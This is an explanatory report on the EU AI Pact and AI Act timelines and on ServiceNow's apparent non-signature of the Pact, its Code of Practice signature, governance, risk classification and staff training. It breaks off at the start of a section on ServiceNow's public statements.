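# ServiceNow, the EU AI Pact and preparation for the EU AI Act

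## What the AI Pact asks of a company

ServiceNow is a US company that sells business software, including generative AI features and a product for tracking an organisation's AI systems. According to some accounts, it signed the EU AI Pact in 2024, but it is not on the lists of signatories published by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Pact is a voluntary scheme in which companies promise to start preparing for the EU's AI law before it requires them to. How much such a promise adds depends on what the law will require anyway, and when.

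### The law the Pact anticipates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules depend on what people use an AI system for. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. High-risk systems, the second level, include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring and safety components in transport networks. Companies may sell and use them under strict requirements. The third level carries only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must let people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act places few or no requirements on everything else, which is most AI. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can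 perform many tasks and which developers build into many systems.

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways, and the rules take effect on different dates for each. Either Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or the system is part of a product that EU product-safety law already covers (Annex I), such as a surgical robot. The first route matters far more for a supplier of office software.

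The Act also divides duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the employer that runs it on applicants is a deployer. A company that sells AI and also uses it on its own staff is both. US suppliers can be covered too, because the Act applies to providers that put systems on the EU market wherever they are established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

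When the first companies signed the Pact, the European Commission's press release *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) said the Act would generally apply two years after entering into force. Prohibitions would apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose AI models after twelve, and the rules for AI in regulated products after thirty-six. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later amended the Act. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

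| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but with a weaker literacy duty |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency (chatbot notices, labels on deepfakes) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to carry machine-readable marks |
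| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that translate them into engineering practice were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The new dates for the high-risk rules are fixed. They replace an earlier mechanism that would have tied the start of the rules to the Commission's view of whether everyone was ready, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman.

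The literacy duty became lighter. Article 4 of the 2024 Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. This was already a duty to try, but it included a level to aim at. Under the new Article 4, which drops that level, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee a specific level in any individual. A&O Shearman reads this as an obligation of means, under which a company must still make an effort but is not responsible for the result.

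### What a signatory promises

The Pact had a slow start. The Commission first called for interest in November 2023. In July 2024, *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Pact was struggling to take off and that the summer workshops on a first draft had been postponed to the autumn. A draft came out two weeks later. *The EU Commission's Draft AI Pact* (Privacy World, 2024) reports that comments were open until 21 August and that more than 550 organisations had by then responded to the original call. On 25 September 2024 the Commission presented just over a hundred signatories. *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* (Kroet) cites a Commission figure of some 700 interested companies, so about one in seven had signed by the launch.

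The AI Pact has two pillars, so an organisation can express interest without signing any pledges. Pillar I is a network, open to companies, charities, academics and civil servants, whose members attend webinars and share experience. Pillar II consists of pledges by companies that provide or deploy AI systems. By December 2025 the Pact had 3,265 organisations, of which a little over 230 had made pledges.

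The EU AI Office (2024), the part of the Commission that also oversees the rules on general-purpose AI models, wrote the pledges, and they fill barely three pages. Every Pillar II signatory makes three core commitments:

- to adopt an AI governance strategy, both to foster the uptake of AI in the organisation and to work towards future compliance with the AI Act;
- to map, to the extent feasible, the AI systems that it provides or deploys in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk;
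- to promote awareness and AI literacy among its staff and others who deal with AI systems on its behalf, allowing for their technical knowledge, experience, education and training, for the context in which they will use the systems, and for the people whom the systems affect.

The first pledge is partly a promise to use more AI, which a company selling or buying the technology would probably do anyway. The second is the most concrete because it calls for an inventory, which a company either has or does not have, though the pledge does not require anyone to publish it. The third anticipates Article 4, and the amendment brought the two closer by removing the law's reference to a sufficient level of literacy, which the pledge never included.

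Beyond the core commitments, a company may choose from ten for developers and seven for deployers, either all at once or a few now and more later. Three of the developer commitments concern risk and data. The developer sets up processes to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, and adopts one policy for high-quality training and testing data and another for mitigating the risks of use. Three more concern control once a system is running. The developer builds in logging to make the system's actions traceable, tells deployers what the system can and cannot do, and takes concrete measures for human oversight of high-risk systems. The remaining four concern openness towards the public, and include designing chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI and marking generated content with watermarks or metadata.

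Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, can make seven similar commitments. Two deal with risk, through mapping possible harm to people's fundamental rights and, again, through human oversight. Three involve labelling deepfakes, labelling AI-written text on matters of public interest, and telling people when they are talking to an AI system. Deployers can also commit to give people a clear explanation when an AI system has helped to produce a decision that harms their health, safety or rights, and to inform workers and their representatives before introducing relevant systems in the workplace.

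The EU AI Office says signatories should leave general-purpose AI models out of their pledges, because a separate voluntary scheme, the Code of Practice, covers them.

Signatories agree to make "best efforts to meet or contribute to" the three core commitments. For the optional ones, the AI Office adds two more conditions, "where relevant in light of future obligations" and "to the extent feasible". All of these conditions apply to the developers' option on mitigating risk, which also repeats the feasibility condition at the end of its own text. A company that chooses this option promises to try, or to help others try, to put policies in place for systems where future obligations make them relevant, as far as is feasible. It could keep that promise and still end up with no such policies, provided it made a real attempt, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that it hadn't.

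Some of this caution is reasonable. The standards for high-risk systems were not available in September 2024, so a firm promising full conformity would have been committing to requirements whose technical detail did not exist. A company that builds a feature on another firm's model may also have no access to the training data, and the AI Office lets such companies declare an intention to contribute as best they can. Still, the common text contains no numbers, no deadlines and no minimum content for a strategy or a training programme. The European Commission's Pact page describes pledges as containing "concrete actions (planned or underway)" with a timeline for adopting them. The common text has neither, so any such detail has to come from the individual company, which may tell the public about its plans "in general terms".

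### How long a pledge lasts and what enforces it

A pledge runs from the day a company submits it until the relevant provisions of the AI Act apply. If the EU delays those provisions, the pledge lasts longer without the company having to sign again. A company that signed on 25 September 2024 and chose the commitment on human oversight for a recruitment tool could expect its pledge to last about 22 months, until the binding rules applied in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus extended that period to about 38 months. For the extra 16 months, the company has only a best-efforts promise where it would have had a legal requirement, and a company that made no pledge has neither.

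Other pledges have already expired. The literacy duty applied from 2 February 2025, so a founding signatory's training pledge was voluntary for little more than four months, and any company that signed later pledged what the law already required. The pledges on chatbot notices and deepfake labels ended when the transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The governance strategy pledge is harder to date because it refers to compliance with the Act as a whole. It presumably lasts until the whole Act applies, which the European Parliament puts at 2 August 2028. The Commission accepts new signatures until then.

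Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. For an older product that stays as it is, the pledge could expire without a legal duty replacing it.

The European Commission states that the pledges are not binding and create no legal obligations, and Jennings-Trace notes in *Some of the world's biggest tech firms have signed up* that a company that ignores its pledge faces no penalty. The Act itself now also provides for binding commitments. When the AI Office investigates a company under its supervision, it can accept commitments from that company, make them binding by decision and fine the company if it breaks them. This procedure is not connected to the Pact pledges.

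Signatories agree to let the AI Office publish the commitments they intend to meet, and they agree to report on the outcome twelve months after publication. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Calls on Industry to Commit to the AI Pact* describes an earlier plan under which companies would report on their progress regularly. The final text provides for only one report, with no prescribed format and no check on the contents.

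### The first year's results

*AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (European Commission, 15 December 2025) summarises those reports. By then the Pact had more than 230 pledgers and the Commission had received 105 reports, with the rest to follow as each company reached its own twelve-month mark. Of the signatories, 63% were based in the EU and 23% in the United States. Software firms, including those that sell software as a service, as ServiceNow does, were the largest group at 37%, and 63% of signatories were both providers and deployers.

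The main finding was that "all signatories have initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments. The Commission had reports from fewer than half of them and did not explain how it knew about the others. A company could also count as having "initiated" a process after a first meeting about an AI strategy. A second claim was that more than half of signatories went beyond the core commitments. The December article lists the extra measures as human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency about AI-generated content. The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, a fact page on the same results, lists them as contributions to a collection of literacy practices, help for start-ups, and the reuse of tools built for the EU's data protection law. The two lists barely overlap, so the figure is a poor measure of any one activity.

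The reports are more informative about what companies found hard. Signatories cited the need to raise awareness of the AI Act inside and outside their organisations, the difficulty of balancing innovation with compliance, and the wait for standards and guidance. They had trouble working out how the Act interacts with other laws, and they worried about how regulators would treat future AI technology. They also commented on the cost. The European Commission says this feedback contributed to its proposal for the Digital Omnibus. Companies that had volunteered to prepare early for the Act therefore helped shape the amendments that relaxed it. However, their complaint about missing standards was accurate, and the EU gave the same reason for the delay.

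Self-reports of this kind are decent evidence that a company has assigned people to a task and can describe what they do, but weak evidence that the work is good. A firm can report a completed inventory that omits its riskiest system, or a training course that nobody finished, and either would get the same tick in the Commission's summary as a thorough job.

When the Pact launched, Digitimes, a technology news outlet, reported concerns that a non-binding pact without several of the largest companies would have little effect. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that those three companies had declined to sign. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Régnier, replied that the Pact was voluntary, that the Commission urged all companies to join and expected more to do so, and that private companies "are entitled to make their own decisions".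 His reply deals better with the missing companies than with the concern that the Pact would have little effect. On that concern, the Commission's case rests on the practical help that participants get and on the December results. The Commission also lists greater visibility and credibility for a company's safeguards as a benefit, but a company can start to gain these on the day it signs, before it has done anything further.

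*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which analyses pledges fifteen AI companies made to the US government in 2023, offers a better defence of voluntary measures in general: they let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and aim for more than avoiding legal risk. This is partly true of the Pact, since signatories did share their training methods. But the AI Act is binding, and companies that never signed the Pact must meet the same requirements on the same dates. A pledge can therefore change only how early and how well a company prepares. Testing whether it does would require comparing signatories with similar firms that did not sign, and the Commission's results cover only signatories.

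## Whether ServiceNow signed the Pact

ServiceNow probably did not sign the Pact. It is missing from all three available lists of signatories and does not seem to have said publicly that it signed. This evidence is not conclusive, because the lists may be out of date and companies don't announce everything they do.

### The lists of signatories

The European Commission press release of 25 September 2024 names no companies. It links to a list on the Pact's web page, but the Commission keeps updating that list, so the page no longer shows the launch version. IR-IA, a research institute for international affairs, reproduced an early version in *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact* (2024). ServiceNow is not among its 125 names. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* (2024) gives a total of 116 at the launch, so IR-IA probably copied the list slightly later,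 after the first additions. Companies that signed at the launch therefore had a little extra time to appear on it.

ServiceNow is also missing from two later versions of the Commission's page. *AI-pakten*, a Swedish translation of the page as it stood on 5 April 2025, lists about 200 companies, and the July 2026 version lists more than 230. Salesforce, SAP, Workday and Atlassian, which also sell business software to large organisations, are on all three lists. BMC Software, a direct competitor of ServiceNow in IT service management, is on the two later ones.

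Companies that signed after the launch were added to the list. The analytics company SAS, which announced its signature in November 2024, is not in the early copy but is on the April 2025 list. According to PharmTech's *ArisGlobal signs European Commission AI Pact* (2025), the software firm ArisGlobal announced its signature on 12 February 2025, and its name was on the Commission's page less than eight weeks later. Signatories also agree in the pledge text to let the EU AI Office publish their commitments, so signing in private is not really an option.

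Names have also disappeared from the list. A company called Chemistree is in the early copy but not on the list of April 2025, and The AI Solution Group was there in April 2025 but gone by July 2026. The Commission gives no reasons on its page. ServiceNow could therefore have signed in late 2024 and dropped out before April 2025 without appearing on any of the three lists, though nothing suggests that it did.

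### ServiceNow's own statements

Companies that sign the Pact have good reason to publicise it, since signing takes little effort and customers ask about AI regulation. Atlassian, which sells software similar to ServiceNow's, sent a representative to the launch in Brussels and published a progress report a year later (Atlassian, 2025). Its five pledges roughly match the three core commitments and two of the options for developers, which are to give deployers information about its AI and to design its systems so that users recognise when they are dealing with AI.

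ServiceNow has written about the AI Act several times without mentioning the Pact. The clearest example is its 2025 announcement *ServiceNow signs the EU AI Code of Practice*, which is about a different voluntary scheme. The announcement lists the earlier AI governance work that the signature builds on, including the AI Control Tower product and the model cards that document what ServiceNow's AI can and cannot do. If the company had already made a pledge to the Commission about the AI Act, this would have been an obvious place to mention it.

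ServiceNow's *How enterprise AI governance gets you EU AI Act ready*, a 2026 post for customers about the rules on high-risk systems, also doesn't mention the Pact. In June 2026 Combiz Abdolrahimi, ServiceNow's head of government affairs and public policy, wrote an op-ed on AI governance in Europe for the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi non-profit that organises investment conferences. The op-ed doesn't mention the Pact either. Searches of ServiceNow's press room, and of the impact and sustainability reports listed on its website, found no claim that the company had signed, although a search can miss a line in a long report.

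A company that signed in 2024 would also have been due to send the AI Office a progress report by about the end of 2025. No such report from ServiceNow has been found. The lack of a report is weaker evidence than the lists, because many of the listed companies had not reported by then either.

### How the claim could have arisen

The claim that ServiceNow signed has several possible explanations, but there is no direct evidence for any of them. One is a delay in publishing the name. The European Commission warns on its page that "some signatories may not appear immediately". But a company that signed in 2024 would have been waiting at least eighteen months by July 2026, while ArisGlobal waited less than two months.

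ServiceNow could also have joined Pillar I, the Pact's open network, without making any pledges, as most participants did. It could then truthfully say that it had joined the AI Pact, and a journalist or salesperson could easily change "joined" to "signed". However, ServiceNow does not mention the network in any of the three texts above.

The most likely explanation is confusion with the Code of Practice, which ServiceNow did sign. Both are voluntary schemes related to the AI Act, and the AI Office handles sign-up for both. The year doesn't fit this explanation, because the Code did not exist until July 2025. Whoever made the mistake would also have had to use the Pact's launch date. The AI Office could confirm whether ServiceNow signed the Pact, because companies sign it by contacting the Office directly. Unless the Office or ServiceNow confirms a signature, anyone assessing the company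 should treat it as a non-signatory.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act's rules on such models. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. On 4 August, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 26 companies, including ServiceNow. The European Commission still listed ServiceNow in April 2026, among 28 companies, and in September 2026, among 21, after several small firms had gone from the list.

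The Code has three chapters. Under the Transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form that documents its model. The Copyright chapter helps it set up the policy on EU copyright law that the Act requires. These two chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter covers how to manage systemic risks, which are risks from the most advanced models, and is relevant only to the few companies that make those models.

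A company may opt out of a chapter, but it must then prove compliance in that area by other means. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission notes below the list. There is no such note about ServiceNow, so it presumably signed at least the Transparency and Copyright chapters. It is less clear whether it also signed the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign that chapter, and those that sign should specify which of their models it will apply to. The public list does not show which of these companies chose to sign it, and ServiceNow's announcement does not name the chapters it signed.

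In the announcement, ServiceNow committed to "aligning our existing responsible AI practices with European standards". It said it already maintained model documentation, had copyright safeguards and carried out regular safety evaluations, and that the Code would give this work a recognised framework. The new element for customers was standardised documentation for use in risk assessments and audits. The company gave no dates and did not identify the models concerned.

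ServiceNow was less careful about what its signature covers. It told customers that when they deploy Now Assist, its generative AI features, they are using AI "with verifiable governance standards". But the Code applies to the models a company itself provides, and ServiceNow's AI also runs on other developers' models, which the signature does not cover. ServiceNow acknowledges its use of those models in describing the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Code also does not deal with particular uses of a model, such as a feature that helps a human resources department answer employees' questions.

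Signing the Code cannot substitute for signing the Pact, because the Pact leaves general-purpose models to the Code, and the Code requires none of the Pact's three core commitments. A company could document all its models perfectly without checking whether its recruitment software counts as high-risk. Of the 21 companies on the Code's list of signatories in September 2026, only nine were on the Pact's list that July. ServiceNow, Anthropic and Mistral AI are only on the Code's list, while SAP, Salesforce, Workday and Atlassian are only on the Pact's.

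### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct

ServiceNow has also joined the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which covers personal data rather than AI. Cloud companies that join follow detailed controls based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. SCOPE Europe, an outside monitoring body in Brussels, assesses whether they comply. The Belgian data protection authority approved the code and accredited SCOPE Europe in May 2021.

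ServiceNow's membership predates the Pact pledges. SCOPE Europe's July 2024 report was valid for a year and already included Now Assist. The monitoring body has since renewed the verification twice (SCOPE Europe, 2025, 2026). The 2026 report, *Verification of Declaration of Adherence*, is valid until July 2027 and also includes ServiceNow's AI agents and AI Control Tower.

For the 2026 renewal, ServiceNow described how it meets each control, compared its list of services with the previous year's, and confirmed that its technical, organisational and contractual arrangements had not changed in any relevant way. SCOPE Europe then chose 18 controls for closer examination, which involves follow-up questions and samples. It relied largely on ServiceNow's certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard, to assess IT security.

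The result was the second of three compliance levels. All three have the same requirements and differ only in the evidence behind them. At the first level, the evidence comes from the company itself. At the second, independent certificates and audits support part of that evidence, and at the third they support all of it. SCOPE Europe therefore depended on ServiceNow's own information wherever no certificate applied, although it could question that information and ask for more.

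AI Control Tower appears in this report, but SCOPE Europe assessed whether ServiceNow's services meet data protection requirements, such as reporting data breaches to customers and giving them audit rights. It did not test how well AI Control Tower governs AI. ServiceNow also confirmed that it trains its staff regularly and adapts the training to their roles, but that training covers security and privacy, so it is not evidence of the AI literacy that the Pact and the AI Act address.

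### What outsiders can verify

| | AI Pact | Code of Practice | EU Cloud Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Early preparation for the AI Act | General-purpose AI models | Personal data in cloud services |
| ServiceNow's position | On none of the three lists | On the Commission's list since August 2025 | Holds a verification valid until July 2027 |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody; signatories report on themselves | The AI Office | SCOPE Europe |
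| What the public can see | Names, and any progress reports that companies publish | Names of signatories that agree to appear | A public register and a report on each verification |

The EU Cloud Code of Conduct is therefore the best documented of the three schemes, though it has the least to do with AI. A customer can look up which products SCOPE Europe assessed, which controls it examined closely and when the verification expires. A customer would learn much less from a Pact signature.

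The Code of Practice falls in between. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a signal of a company's "intent to adhere", and the AI Office then monitors whether the company does. The Commission said it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had not fully implemented the Code straight after signing. Its powers to request information, obtain access to models or order a recall took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

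The Commission's guidance on signing does not provide for public reports on individual companies, so outsiders can use the list to confirm that ServiceNow signed the Code, but not whether it has complied. Customers can learn more by asking ServiceNow for the standardised documentation it promised them and checking which models the documentation covers.

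## What ServiceNow did on governance, risk mapping and staff training

ServiceNow made no known pledge under the Pact, but the Pact's three core commitments are still a fair standard for judging its conduct, because any company that sells AI in the EU has reason to organise its governance, identify its high-risk systems and train its staff. ServiceNow has described its governance in some detail and its training only in outline. It has published almost nothing about which of its products the AI Act would treat as high-risk.

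### Governance

In 2024, the year the Pact was launched, ServiceNow's human resources department set up its own AI governance model. According to a ServiceNow article, a steering committee of senior HR staff and experts in AI, law and IT helps the business choose AI tools. Each proposed use goes through a risk assessment before the department buys or builds anything. The company says it requires bias testing, continued monitoring and a "human in the loop", and that it does not let AI make employment decisions automatically. HR was a sensible place to start, because employment is on the Act's list of high-risk areas in Annex III.

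A second body, the Digital Technology AI Council, covers AI across departments. It brings together developers, architects, project managers, compliance staff and executives, according to ServiceNow's white paper *The Four Essential Elements to Responsible AI Governance*. The council aims to keep practice consistent across departments, comply with regulation, make policies usable for teams, manage risk throughout a system's life, and check regularly that controls work.

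The council's 44 control objectives are more specific. A control objective states what a safeguard has to achieve, for example that someone can later trace what an AI system did. The council derived them from the AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations. It then built the objectives into the company's software development process and tools. Everything ServiceNow builds or buys is supposed to go through that process. This is a better design than a separate policy document, because a team can forget a policy more easily than a step in its normal work.

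It is unclear how widely the 44 objectives apply. The council grew out of the department that runs ServiceNow's own technology, and one stated aim of the programme is that AI "works for all ServiceNow employees". The company also says it has built responsible AI into its platform, but does not say whether every product it sells must meet the objectives. The products matter most because the Act places its heaviest duties on providers. ServiceNow does not appear to have published how many systems have gone through the process or how many failed a check.

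ServiceNow says its oversight includes internal committees and consultations with outside experts, but it does not name the experts. It also has "AI stewards", employees who oversee governance, advise on the use of data and help AI projects with compliance.

In *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, ServiceNow's general counsel, Elmer (2025), mentions the stewards and announces that the company has obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is the best outside evidence of ServiceNow's AI governance, since certification involves an audit. The announcement does not name the certifying body.

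The certificate covers the management system behind ServiceNow's AI, including its agents and tools. An auditor checks whether the company has a working procedure for assessing a feature's risks, not whether the feature itself is fair or accurate. Elmer blurs this distinction in the main text, writing that the certificate "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards". The scope, given in a footnote, covers ServiceNow as a producer and provider of AI but does not mention it as a user, so the HR committee's work is probably outside it.

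The footnote refers to a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. This type of document records which of the standard's controls a company applies. Companies can select among the controls, so customers should ask for the statement.

The certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act either. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post about a newer European standard, adamleonsmith writes that the AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the Act as adopted. Authorities presume compliance only for high-risk systems that follow a harmonised European standard, as the European Parliament explains, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one.

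BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found nothing in the standard on three of the article's duties: a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. BSI was presenting the newer European standard at the time, so it had a reason to stress the gaps, but the AI Office's earlier view was similar. If ServiceNow provides any high-risk system, it will need procedures that its certificate does not cover.

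### Risk mapping

ServiceNow does not seem to have published a list of its products by risk class under the AI Act. Its model cards are the obvious place to look, but Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, does not list a risk class among their components. She says the cards cover a model's purpose, training data, performance, limitations and ethical issues, and she relates them to the NIST framework.

Even a very good model card could not answer the question, because the Act classifies AI systems by intended use, and a model is only one component of a system. The same language model could summarise meetings in one product and score job applicants in another.

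ServiceNow's 65-page handbook, *Responsible AI Guidelines 2026* (2026), mentions the Act's high-risk category once, in a list of things the company is still "working to provide".

On a web page about testing, ServiceNow defines high-risk AI as systems that could cause significant legal, ethical or reputational harm. This includes uses that the AI Act flags, such as public benefits decisions, and others that the company's own assessments identify. Once ServiceNow labels a system high-risk, its testers look for rare but serious failures, such as the exclusion of a qualified job candidate, try to manipulate the inputs and measure accuracy for different groups of people. They review the system again when the model changes, the product reaches new countries or users, or the law changes. The process sounds thorough, but ServiceNow does not say which products have been through it, and a product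 could be high-risk under the company's definition but not under the Act.

Customers may be able to see more, possibly including a classification, in ServiceNow's support articles on its AI. Eliza (2024), another employee, notes that these articles, which include a responsible AI FAQ, require an account with support access. SAP (2025), a competitor that did sign the Pact, has a public FAQ on its alignment with the AI Act, which covers whether SAP checked its own AI for prohibited practices and where customers can find compliance documents.

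ServiceNow clearly has the means to classify its AI systems. It says that its HR department can see the company's AI inventory in AI Control Tower. It also sells customers a questionnaire, described in its *Assessment templates reference*, for deciding whether a system may be subject to the Act and which risk class it falls into. The company may well have classified its own products this way. The Pact would not have required it to publish the results, and no outsider is known to have checked them.

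The 44 control objectives do not fill this gap. A company maps controls to a law by deciding which steps in its own process will meet the law's requirements, such as logging or human oversight. To map systems to the high-risk list, it checks whether each product's intended use is on the list. A company that mapped only its controls could have excellent logging everywhere and still not know which products need a conformity assessment, or which ones it must register in the EU's database, a duty that the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes.

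Outsiders should eventually be able to check that database, but not before the Annex III rules apply in December 2027, and many older products may never appear in it.

### An illustration: summarising HR cases and ranking applicants

Suppose a software company sells employers two tools. One summarises HR cases, which are the questions, requests and complaints that employees send to HR. The other ranks job applicants. The first tool resembles Now Assist, which ServiceNow's *Now Assist Accessibility Conformance Report* (2026) describes as summarising chats, cases and incidents. The ranking tool is hypothetical. Neither result below is an official classification of a ServiceNow product.

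The most detailed guide to such cases is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May 2026. No final version appears to have been published. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them.

The provider first checks the tool's intended purpose against Annex III, which plainly covers ranking applicants, under recruitment. The Commission cites a very similar tool, which gives recruiters a "top 5 candidates" list, as an example of a high-risk system.

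The summariser is harder to classify. Annex III also covers AI used to make decisions about the terms of someone's work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. A question about a payslip involves none of these, but a leave request can, because the Commission treats refusing leave as a decision about the terms of work. The Commission also counts AI as making a decision when a person formally decides but relies significantly on the AI's output.

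A use on the list can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

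The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly, and none of them applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance or reliability, and it includes ranking applicants on their CVs.

A neutral summary could count as preparation. The Commission would exempt a tool that compiles attendance records into reports for managers, as long as it gives no scores, flags or recommendations. But the Commission also says that sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and leaving an employee's medical reason for requesting leave out of a summary is much the same. None of the Commission's employment examples is a case summariser, so the provider would have to make the argument for exemption itself.

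| What the tool does | Likely result under the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a question about a payslip | Not high-risk | The use is not in Annex III |
| Summarises a leave request for an HR officer | Probably exempt | The summary is preparation, if it is neutral and complete enough |
| Summarises the request and recommends refusal | High-risk | A specific recommendation is more than preparation |
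| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | Profiling rules out every exception |

Adding a human reviewer would not take the ranking tool out of the high-risk class, because the Commission treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems. ServiceNow's rule that a person must stay in the loop for its own HR tools is a useful safeguard, but it does not determine whether those tools are high-risk.

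The answer can also change as a product develops. Fortune (2026) reported in May that ServiceNow was offering AI that could resolve an employee's HR case autonomously. "Advisory AI has run its course," said Amit Zavery, the company's president and chief product officer. Under the draft, the Commission would assess linked AI components together when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A summariser that is exempt on its own could therefore lose the exemption as part of an agent that decides leave requests. An agent that only sends employees a copy of their payslip would not raise this problem. For an inventory to be useful, the company has to record what each agent may decide and update the entry whenever that changes.

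The seller, as provider, classifies the tool. If the tool is high-risk, the seller must meet requirements before putting it on the market, including risk management, logging, data quality and instructions for use. The employer, as deployer, has its own duties when using the tool. If ServiceNow sold the summariser and also used it on its own employees' cases, the HR steering committee would deal with its duties as deployer. Its duties as provider would depend on the product classification, which it has not made public.

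### Staff training

Bloomberg Law's *When Staff AI Adoption Stalls Out, Influencers Get Called In* (2025) gives the most concrete account of how ServiceNow trains its own staff. In November 2025, a small team under Jayney Howson, a learning and development executive, was responsible for getting 28,000 employees trained on AI over the next three years. The team picked 1,000 high performers who were already avid AI users and offered them company merchandise and recognition for teaching their colleagues. It advises them on how to run a session, "and then we kind of leave them to it", Howson said.

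This is a cheap way to reach a large workforce, with about one teacher for every 28 employees, and people may listen more readily to a colleague than to a compliance department. But the quality will vary, and enthusiasts are likely to be better at showing what AI can do than at explaining when to distrust it. The Pact's literacy commitment includes the context in which staff use AI and the people it affects. For an HR officer who reads AI summaries, that would mean learning that a summary can omit the fact that should decide the case. Bloomberg Law presents the programme as a response to slow adoption of AI, and no public source shows whether it covers such risks.

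The programme's timetable runs to late 2028, while the Act's literacy duty has applied since February 2025. ServiceNow may have trained many people before the programme began, but it has not published how many.

Its other training figures are mostly about customers. ServiceNow (2026) reported that ServiceNow University, its learning platform, had nearly 2 million learners a year after its launch, and that employee participation had grown by 24% in a year. The company did not say how many employees took part or how many of them studied AI. Even if all 28,000 employees took part, they would be only about 1.4% of the learners. The European Union says the duty concerns a company's own staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, so courses for customers do not count towards ServiceNow's duty, though they can help those customers meet their own.

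The responsible AI handbook, dated April 2026, is better evidence of what ServiceNow wants people to know. It is for anyone who builds, configures or uses the company's AI, including customers. Its worksheets include questions for teams about who could be harmed, what happens if the AI makes the wrong decision, and whether people can challenge the result. The handbook also helps teams separate tasks that AI can handle alone from those a person should review or do. In one example, an AI system approves a routine equipment request automatically but pauses for a person when an accommodation request involves an employee's personal information.

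This would be good training material for the HR officer in the illustration. But ServiceNow only "strongly" encourages people to read the handbook and admits that much of the content "is aspirational". The handbook gives no figures on how many employees have read it or completed a worksheet.

ServiceNow's *EU AI Act compliance explained* advises other businesses to develop AI literacy among their employees. No outside body is known to have checked how well ServiceNow does this itself. A customer could ask for the course content and the completion rates for each role, starting with the people who build HR products and those who use AI on HR cases.

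## What ServiceNow said in public about the AI Act

ServiceNow has mostly talked about how its products help customers comply with the AI Act, and much less about its own compliance. Its head of government affairs has argued in general terms for AI governance and against burdensome rules. A trade association that ServiceNow joined in 2019 has taken the detailed positions on what the law should be.

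### Help for customers

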